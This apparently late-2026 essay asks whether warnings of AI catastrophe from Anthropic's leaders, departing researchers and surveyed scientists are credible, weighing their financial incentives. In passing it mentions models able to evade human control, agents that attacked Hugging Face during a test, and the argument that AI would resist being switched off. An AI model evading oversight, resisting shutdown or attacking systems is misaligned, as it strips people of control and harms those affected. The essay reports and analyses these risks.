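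Anthropic had agreed to buy $517 billion of computing capacity in the 11 months to August. If Amodei changed his mind over the summer, most of those contracts must predate the change, and serving existing customers takes a lot of computing. But the contracts still commit the company in the opposite direction, because having to pay for the capacity gives it a stronger reason to use it.

Accepting embedded evaluators is better evidence than calling for a slowdown, because a dishonest company has more to lose from it than an honest one. Any company that accepts them gives up some privacy and convenience, but one that breaks its own safety rules also risks exposure. Altman promised within a day or so that OpenAI would accept them too.

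In October, Anthropic began working with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the commitment but writes that the companies aren't giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect. That is a fair reason to limit access, but a company with something to hide would give the same reason, so the evaluators' own account of what they couldn't see will be worth reading.

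### Anthropic's delay in November

Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also outlined legislation. He wrote that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* quotes him as saying that no incident or suspected incident caused the delay.

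If that is accurate, the delay is better evidence of general fear than OpenAI's pauses were, because a company worried only about its latest accident would have had no reason to delay. It was also expensive. If the next model were to bring in $20 billion a year, an invented figure, a six-week delay would cost about $2.3 billion in sales and give rivals six more weeks to catch up.

But Anthropic also benefited from the delay. Amodei said it had let the company move people onto security work and fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. A company that handles other firms' data would want to fix those anyway, so part of the cost was what Quek calls reducible. Delaying voluntarily also put Anthropic in a better position to ask Congress to slow everyone else.

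The 14-day wait was much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. If a company produced a new frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would keep each model out of research for 12% of the time until the next one arrived, compared with 50% to 75% for a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic took on a small part of the burden it thinks everyone should carry. That choice is equally consistent with a sincere fear of falling behind and an insincere gesture.

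Anthropic could easily reverse the delay, but Amodei said the company would extend it if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety by January. METR's evaluators may be able to say whether the company applied any standard when it decided. Nobody can judge investors' reaction from the share price, because the announcement came on the day the price jumped amid the encryption rumour.

### The cost in Washington

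On 5 October Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, sent Amodei a letter accusing him of an "alarmist approach". He wrote that he couldn't understand how Amodei could ask Americans to invest while "warning those same Americans that your product could ultimately lead to their extinction". According to *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026), Moreno cited Amodei's and Evan Hubinger's estimates of the danger. He also quoted Amodei telling CNN that he agreed with Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned, "on far more than I disagree". Moreno wanted Amodei to talk about how the technology could defend the country.

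The letter is evidence that Anthropic's warnings, and not some other policy, were making it enemies, though a letter does a company no direct harm and Moreno's party lost its Senate majority four weeks later. Anthropic could also have foreseen the hostility by then. Senators had listened politely to Altman's warnings in May 2023, but by September 2026 Amodei knew from David Sacks's attack a year earlier that warnings of catastrophe irritated the Trump administration. A warning given in that climate comes closer to a statement against interest than one given in 2023.

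Anthropic lost far more in its dispute with the Pentagon, but that dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not about warnings. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced on 27 February that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and formally did so on 3 March. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products.

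The courts have split over the designation, which rests on two laws. In August a district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech, as Nolan reports. It found that one of the laws required a bad motive, which Anthropic didn't have. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether the Pentagon's concern was reasonable. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer some questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic's claim that a possible military operation would break its terms of use.

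Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, with support from 17 former national security officials. On 18 November the administration urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

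This sacrifice does well on most of the tests. The designation and the judgments are public. Anthropic has borne the consequences of its refusal for months, when it could presumably have ended the dispute by accepting the Pentagon's terms. In its S-1 it warned of "significant reputational harm" and of customers who might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Anthropic may also have benefited in less visible ways. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that a ban by the military may attract some investors while it repels others, and Anthropic's valuation rose that spring while the ban was in force.

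But the refusal is weak evidence that Amodei fears AI will cause human extinction. A person can object to mass surveillance because he values privacy, and to autonomous weapons because today's models make too many mistakes, without expecting AI to kill everyone. Suppose, with invented figures, that an executive who feared extinction would refuse the Pentagon with probability 0.3 and one who didn't would refuse with probability 0.2. A listener who had put the chance that Amodei feared extinction at 50% should then raise it to 60%. The refusal is much stronger evidence against the claim that Anthropic would never put a principle ahead of a contract.

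In the last week of February, Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause over catastrophic risk, yet three days later it accepted a government ban to protect civil liberties and keep limits on weapons. One possible reason for the difference is that refusing the government lost Anthropic a customer, while a long pause could have left it behind its competitors.

### Selling shares in a danger

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Amodei on 27 October, the day after Anthropic published its S-1, concerned that the company had disclosed such grave risks while preparing the largest share sale in history. According to Common Dreams' *Warren Warns AI Giant Could Leave 'Americans Holding the Bag'*, she argued that the money would speed up the technology whose risks he wanted time to manage. She also noted that millions of people with retirement savings in index funds would soon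 own Anthropic's shares, whether they wanted to or not. Public pension funds had raised their own concerns, and six state financial officers pointed to the same tension between the company's warnings and its listing.

Senators from both parties criticised Amodei, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he was warning people to win political favour. Moreno wanted him to stop frightening the public, while Warren thought the public had good reason to be frightened and wanted more scrutiny before the sale.

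A company can consistently disclose a danger and then sell shares, since securities law requires the disclosure. What Anthropic would do with the money may be harder to reconcile with Amodei's wish to slow recursive self-improvement. The Week quotes Jasmine Sun's prediction in The New York Times that Anthropic would buy "more compute to reach recursive self-improvement before its rivals do".

At least 80 researchers, executives and academics made this charge in what people called the "misanthropic statement", shortly before the shares began trading on 19 November. They said Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and accused it of undercutting its own safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving rules. The signatories included Judea Pearl, a Turing Award winner, and Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute.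 The National quotes Tegmark as saying that the company's leaders warn of extinction in public but are "pedal to the metal" in private, and boast to prospective investors that self-improving AI is their "competitive advantage".

If Anthropic's leaders said that to investors, it is the kind of evidence a court would want. It would show that they see the dangerous capability as commercially valuable, so they have a strong motive to pursue it whatever they fear. It wouldn't show that their warnings are false or insincere, because a government can fear nuclear weapons and also regard its own as an advantage.

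### The race to the top

Amodei answered this criticism before the statement appeared. On 21 October he replied on X to Nathan Calvin, who thought Anthropic still hadn't engaged with the main objections to its draft bill. Amodei said Anthropic was running a "race to the top" that would raise standards for everyone by showing that a company could build AI responsibly and still succeed. He said this would work only if the company was at the frontier. He listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money but made AI safer, and conceded that the company could have handled some of Calvin's points better.

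His main example was the four months between February and June when only a small group of partners could use Mythos. He thought Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also mentioned Anthropic's role in California's SB 53 and its refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control. That refusal could reflect concern about a rival power as easily as concern about extinction.

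Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons may be the best example on this list. Amodei said they are so strict that biologists joke about them and rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. Any biologist can check whether Claude refuses harmless questions. Anthropic loses customers for as long as it keeps the safeguards, and unlike the Pentagon dispute, this loss bears directly on the warning that AI could cause mass deaths. A company that saw no such danger would be tempted to loosen the safeguards, though it might still keep them for fear of lawsuits or regulators.

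But Amodei chose the nine decisions himself, so they don't show how often Anthropic chooses safety when safety is expensive. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't. A useful list would also include the decisions that went the other way.

In his November essay, Amodei explained how he thinks the race to the top works. When a researcher joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He wrote that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He also admitted the main difficulty, which is that a leading company "accelerates the field" as well as raising other companies' standards.

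Some evidence supports him. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published safety frameworks within about eight months of Anthropic's 2023 policy, and Altman quickly matched the promise about evaluators. But companies can also lower their standards in response to competitors. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Ten months later Anthropic made its own pledge depend on what competitors were doing.

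Nobody has measured whether a careful leader does more good by improving other companies' practices than harm by hurrying them. If a leader improved everyone's practices enough to cut the risk of catastrophe by a quarter, but hurried everyone enough to raise that risk by a third, the two effects would cancel exactly. Amodei also concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to lead, because he thinks Anthropic could keep most of its influence while doing less to speed things up.

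The argument does answer the charge of hypocrisy, though. Someone who sincerely fears AI but thinks others will build it anyway can reasonably decide to build it more carefully. Altman reasoned similarly in his 2015 e-mail. Anthropic's continued racing therefore doesn't prove that its leaders disbelieve their own warnings.

The same argument would justify racing at any level of fear. Suppose an executive thinks that his company's example lowers the risk of catastrophe by a fifth. If he puts the risk at 25% without his company, he will race to bring it down to 20%. If he puts it at 1%, he will race to bring it down to 0.8%, and will also make a lot of money. If he thinks there is no risk at all, he will race for the money and can still give the same warning and justification as the executive who puts the risk at 25%. An observer can't use the racing to distinguish between them, because all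 three would race and the likelihood ratio is therefore one. At most, racing suggests that an executive doesn't think his own company makes matters worse, or doesn't care.

Amodei could make his position more informative by saying what would cause him to quit the race. In the November essay, he wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He didn't say what evidence would change the company's mind, who would judge it, or how outsiders would know. The pledge that Anthropic dropped in February at least made stopping depend on how its safeguards compared with its models' abilities.

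## Do people with less to gain from AI say the same?

The race doesn't show whether executives believe their own warnings, so a listener needs independent support for them, as a judge would for a doubtful confession. That support would have to come from people who don't profit when an AI company attracts publicity, investment or favorable rules. The strongest support would come from people who lost money by speaking.

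### Three people who left

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to forecast AI's progress and left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. OpenAI wanted departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and it could cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose about $1.7 million, roughly 85% of his family's wealth. After Vox reported on the agreements that May, OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's shares, so he lost nothing. But courts consider the harm a speaker could foresee, and he had expected to lose the money when he refused.

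Until that May, the agreements also meant that other former employees' silence was hardly any evidence that they felt safe. Someone who thought OpenAI was reckless had to choose between saying so and keeping the money, and most people would keep the money.

Kokotajlo told The New York Times that he saw a 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. His refusal to sign is very strong evidence that he was sincere. It is much weaker evidence for the 70% estimate, because he had worked on AI risk before OpenAI hired him and must already have had some of his fear. He has also gained since then. He runs the AI Futures Project, a non-profit whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* made him well known, though he could hardly have counted on that when he turned down $1.7 million.

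Geoffrey Hinton gave up less money. He was 75 when he left Google in May 2023, he gave his age as one of his reasons, and Google had paid $44 million for his start-up ten years earlier. But he risked the reputation of his life's work. He had spent decades on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, and he told The New York Times that part of him now regretted it. Not long before, he had thought that machines cleverer than people were at least 30 years away. On Calvert's argument, an enthusiast's warning is the strongest evidence, so Hinton's change of mind was informative. His many warnings since then have added less, because people expect them. He also said that Google had acted responsibly, which a man with a grudge would probably have left out. He did have some stake in the industry, having invested in Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models.

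Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He left after four months, and staff get no shares until they have worked there for six, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her. If he had thought the danger was a sales story, he would have had good reason to stay two more months for the shares. Most of his former colleagues became multimillionaires when the company listed in November, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026).

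Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI, which investors valued at $1.25 trillion that month. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that he called them "blood money" in a talk at Stanford University but admitted that he liked money. After some ridicule he promised to give their whole value to AI safety organisations, which he hasn't named. If warnings lower the value of AI companies, he was speaking against his financial interest. If they raise it, as the publicity argument holds, his post helped his OpenAI shares, and his remark about Anthropic's valuation doesn't address that gain. But giving up shares in one company for a chance of slightly raising the price of another would be a strange way to make money.

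He also gained attention, since more than 100 million people saw his posts. But he told the news agency AFP, visibly tired by two months of publicity, that he was "very surprised by everything", so the attention can't have been his motive.

Coxon's most useful testimony is about his colleagues. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their words for the press, but added, "I hear the same people express fear privately", according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He told WIRED that people inside Anthropic used the phrases "endgame" and "crunch time". The Tenth Circuit prefers direct evidence of what a speaker thought to guesses about his incentives, and Coxon had firsthand knowledge of these conversations. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). If he is right, the leaders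 understate their fears in public, whereas critics accuse them of exaggerating. He may still have overestimated his colleagues' sincerity, because people in an office where everyone worries have reasons to sound worried.

He knew less about the danger itself. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. He also told Mills that he feared Anthropic would compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he hadn't seen it do so. That admission weakens his own case against the company, so it is more credible than his accusation that neither company was acting responsibly.

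Hinton and Coxon both reject the self-serving part of the companies' message. Hinton told Channel 4 News that it was good that Anthropic at least warned of the dangers, but he doubted that it should press on for fear that China would get there first. Coxon called the same reasoning "a hubristic gamble". *Williamson* requires listeners to separate a damaging remark from the self-serving remarks around it. Here, two people outside the companies support the warning but dispute the argument for pressing on.

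### One who stayed

Evan Hubinger wrote his post about the odds of extinction the next day, in a reply agreeing with Coxon. Hubinger kept his job, so he fails Meredith Whittaker's test. But he admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which was more specific than anything Coxon conceded. He added that the company was "not clearly on track" to have one, according to Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*. His own team works on alignment, so he was admitting that his work was unfinished, which didn't make any product sound better.

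State of AI argued that no bank running a huge share sale would want such a headline just before it, and took Anthropic's lack of any response as a sign that events had overtaken the company. That seems right about the company, but it is weaker evidence about Hubinger, since nobody outside knows what he risked. Anthropic doesn't appear to have punished him, and employees risk little by making such remarks if their workplace tolerates them.

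Such remarks are also less surprising at Anthropic than elsewhere, because it attracts people who already fear AI. Coxon joined it for its reputation for safety. Its head of safeguards research, Mrinank Sharma, had resigned in February with a letter saying that the world was "in peril". Employees' worry therefore partly reflects whom the company recruits, and they would probably say much the same if the danger were small. But the concern extends beyond Anthropic. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

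### Scientists outside the companies

Yoshua Bengio has spent his career at a university in Montreal, although he co-founded an AI company, Element AI, that a larger firm bought in 2020. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, which many governments support. In March 2026 he told Canada's House of Commons that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon" and that deploying them was unacceptable, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). He worries most about AI that acts on its own instead of answering questions.

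Since 2025 Bengio has also run LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI that understands the world without pursuing goals in it. Donors gave it about $30 million at the start. Its research is worth much more if systems that pursue goals are dangerous, so even he now has an interest in the warning. But that interest is small compared with what someone of his standing could have earned from an AI company, and it arose after his public warnings.

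Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, made a similar statement after Coxon resigned. Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

### What AI researchers say in surveys

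People who speak out are unusual, and a survey at least asks the quiet ones too. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the largest series of such surveys. In December 2024 it emailed 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading AI conferences or journals, and it published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that 2,052 of them replied, about 10%, and that AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the replies.

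For the main question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across this and two other versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The question also covers outcomes in which everyone survives but humans permanently lose control to machines, so the median is not an estimate of extinction risk alone.

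The median answer to the same question was 5% in the 2023 survey, so it has since doubled, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, and when about half of them give 5% or less and the other half 10% or more, a few different answers can double the median. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), between 41% and 51% of respondents had already given about 10% or more in 2023, depending on the wording of the question.

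In 2023, a separate group of researchers estimated the chance of extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by humans' inability to control AI. Their median was 10% and their mean 19.4%, both higher than the estimates for extinction or disempowerment from AI by any route, even though the narrower event can't be more likely than the wider one that includes it. Each researcher answered only one version, so no individual contradicted himself, but the change of wording moved the median as much as a year of progress in AI did.

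Other surveys asked different questions and got different answers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that in 2019 the median researcher gave a 2% chance that human-level AI would have an "extremely bad" effect in the long run, with extinction as the example. Portfolio describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. Both findings are compatible with the AI Impacts survey. A person can put the chance of disaster at 10% if asked and still worry more about fake news. Many of AI Impacts' respondents apparently did, since 83% thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half thought so about powerful AI with the wrong goals.

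### Who answers

If nine in ten researchers ignore a survey, the result depends on who replies. Suppose researchers who put the risk at 10% or more are three times as likely to reply as the others. Then the 51% in the sample would correspond to 26% of everyone invited. If they are twice as likely, the figure is 34%. A real fear among a quarter of the field would still be striking, but it would not be the typical view.

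A threefold difference is probably too large, because AI Impacts presented the survey as about progress in AI, and invited researchers had to open it to learn that it also asked about extinction. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, also looked for signs of bias in the 2023 survey and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That check covers traits such as seniority or region but can't cover opinions, since nobody knows what the people who didn't reply think.

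At least one sceptic declined to take part in the 2023 survey because of its questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, thought many of them took the "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts thinks its latest sample also contains too few researchers from frontier AI companies, because those companies now publish less. That makes the sample more independent of the industry but less familiar with its newest models.

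An extreme case shows how much selection can affect the answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard University, using a slightly altered version of the question. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%.

A smaller survey gives some reason to doubt that AI researchers are the right people to ask. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many machine learning experts had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Only about a fifth had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that a system with almost any goal would have reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with these ideas. Reading the arguments may make people worry, or people who already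 worry may be more likely to read them.

### Are these sources independent?

The sources have more in common than their different employers suggest. Kokotajlo worked at AI Impacts before he joined OpenAI. Hubinger interned at OpenAI under Christiano and worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. AI Impacts has taken money from donors who want to reduce the danger from AI. These ties are not improper, since people who think a danger is neglected naturally fund and join the groups that study it. But many of the sources learned the same arguments from a few writers.

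Suppose, using invented figures, that the argument that AI will escape human control has a 90% chance of persuading a thoughtful person if the danger is real and a 40% chance if it isn't. A listener who thinks the danger is 20% likely to be real should raise that to 36% on learning that one such person believes the argument. If two more have worked through it separately and agree, he should raise it to 74%. If they believe it because the first person does, he should stay at 36%. Hinton and Bengio were unconvinced for years before changing their minds, so their belief is probably stronger evidence than that of people who took up the fear as students.

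Language models are the clearest example of agreement without independence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. They also answered about 10%, probably because, according to the paper, they were repeating published polls and reflecting their developers' choices. Human experts read published polls too, so their answers may not be independent either.

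### Reassurance from people who sell AI

The same test applies to people who say there is little to fear. Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI companies use. In June 2025 he said he disagreed with almost everything Dario Amodei said, and accused him of believing that AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2017 that talk of doomsday was "pretty irresponsible". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 essay that AI would save the world. He used Yandle's idea of bootleggers and Baptists, casting the chief executives who wanted licences as the bootleggers. But Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups, which would have to pay to comply with new rules, so he has a financial interest in opposing them.

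These are ordinary self-serving statements. A seller would probably reassure the public whether or not his product was safe. Suppose he would do so with probability 0.9 if the product is safe and 0.7 if it is dangerous. His reassurance should then lower a listener's belief in the danger from 20% to 16%. It should not raise that belief, because having a motive to reassure people is not evidence that he is hiding a danger.

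Zuckerberg's later statement deserves more credit. In July 2025, when he announced that Meta was pursuing superintelligence, he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that the company would have to be careful about which models it released openly. Meta had promoted open release for years, so this was awkward to admit.

The sellers' disagreement is also evidence about whether warnings are good for business. Nvidia would gain as much as anyone if investors thought AI was immensely powerful. Yet Huang treats talk of catastrophe as harmful, which suggests that he expects it to hurt Nvidia more than it helps. Nvidia also wants to sell chips to China, and fear of AI strengthens the case for banning those sales. The balance may differ for Anthropic, which can present itself as the careful company.

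Andreessen's main argument should be judged separately from his investments. He wrote that AI can't want to kill anyone because it is code and isn't alive. But something can pursue a target without being alive, as a heat-seeking missile does. Agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, although no one had settled whether they wanted anything.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is harder to dismiss. He called fears of extinction "preposterously ridiculous" in 2023, while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. He has kept that view since leaving Meta in late 2025, which is a sign of sincerity because his circumstances have changed. But his new company builds AI on principles different from those of language models, so he gains if people think language models are a dead end. He argues that language models don't understand the physical world well enough to become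 dangerously intelligent, and that the desire to dominate comes from the evolution of social animals, not from intelligence. The usual reply to the second point, known as instrumental convergence, is that a machine could seek power without any desire to dominate, because power helps with almost any goal. People's financial interests can't settle that disagreement, because it is about how machines would behave.

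### Sceptics with less at stake

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have no comparable stake in AI companies. Their reputations depend partly on scepticism, since they wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*, but they have also criticised the industry for years. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* makes three arguments relevant to catastrophe.

One argument is that new methods become useful products slowly, and that organisations take even longer to rebuild their work around them. American factories needed about 40 years to make full use of electric motors. If AI spreads at a similar pace, people will have time to notice failures and correct them.

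They also argue that people can control an AI whose goals are imperfect. Engineers already limit what software can reach, monitor it, and design systems to fail safely, and they can use weaker AI to help watch stronger AI. They doubt that anyone would give an important job to a system that misunderstands its instructions, because the system would already have failed at less important ones.

The weakness of the argument about speed is that it describes customers, whereas AI companies can use a new model in their own research on the day they finish it. Amodei, Hubinger and Coxon locate the danger there. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that research also has slow parts, such as experiments and collecting data from the real world. The most important disagreement between the two sides is probably about how much those parts would slow a company whose researchers are mostly machines, and neither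 side has much evidence yet.

The Hugging Face attack supports their view that the remedies are familiar, since better isolation and monitoring might have stopped it. But it also counts against their position, because the agents were only taking a test, and their failure didn't depend on anyone first trusting them with an important job.

### Ten per cent of what?

Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Other estimates vary widely. Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several from people who have worked at AI companies. A 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute produced much lower figures. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* puts the experts' median near 3%. The median for the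 tournament's "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, was 0.38%.

| Who | Estimate | Event | Deadline or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | Extinction | By 2100 |
| Experts in the same tournament | 3% | Extinction | By 2100 |
| Median AI researcher | 10% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None |
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Within ten years |
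| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction | None stated |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% (as reported) | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless because they describe different events, and even the definition of "catastrophe" varies. IDM also describes a panel of 272 experts who thought that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but their definition included losses of $100 billion.

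Most of these people believe the risk is too large to ignore. If they are right, Andreessen's position is wrong, but the risk could still be 1% or 70%. Narayanan and Kapoor explained in a 2024 essay why such estimates are so unreliable. A forecaster can get a probability from how often similar things have happened, from a tested theory of how the thing works, or from personal judgement. Human extinction has no precedent and nobody has a tested theory of superintelligence, so forecasters have to rely on judgement. A forecaster's record on ordinary questions is little evidence of how well he judges rare disasters.

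People with little to gain can still forecast badly. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had no product to sell, but their forecast was further off than the experts'. Coxon's forecast can also be checked soon. He told AFP that self-improving AI could produce "highly dangerous, highly advanced AI systems by the end of 2027".
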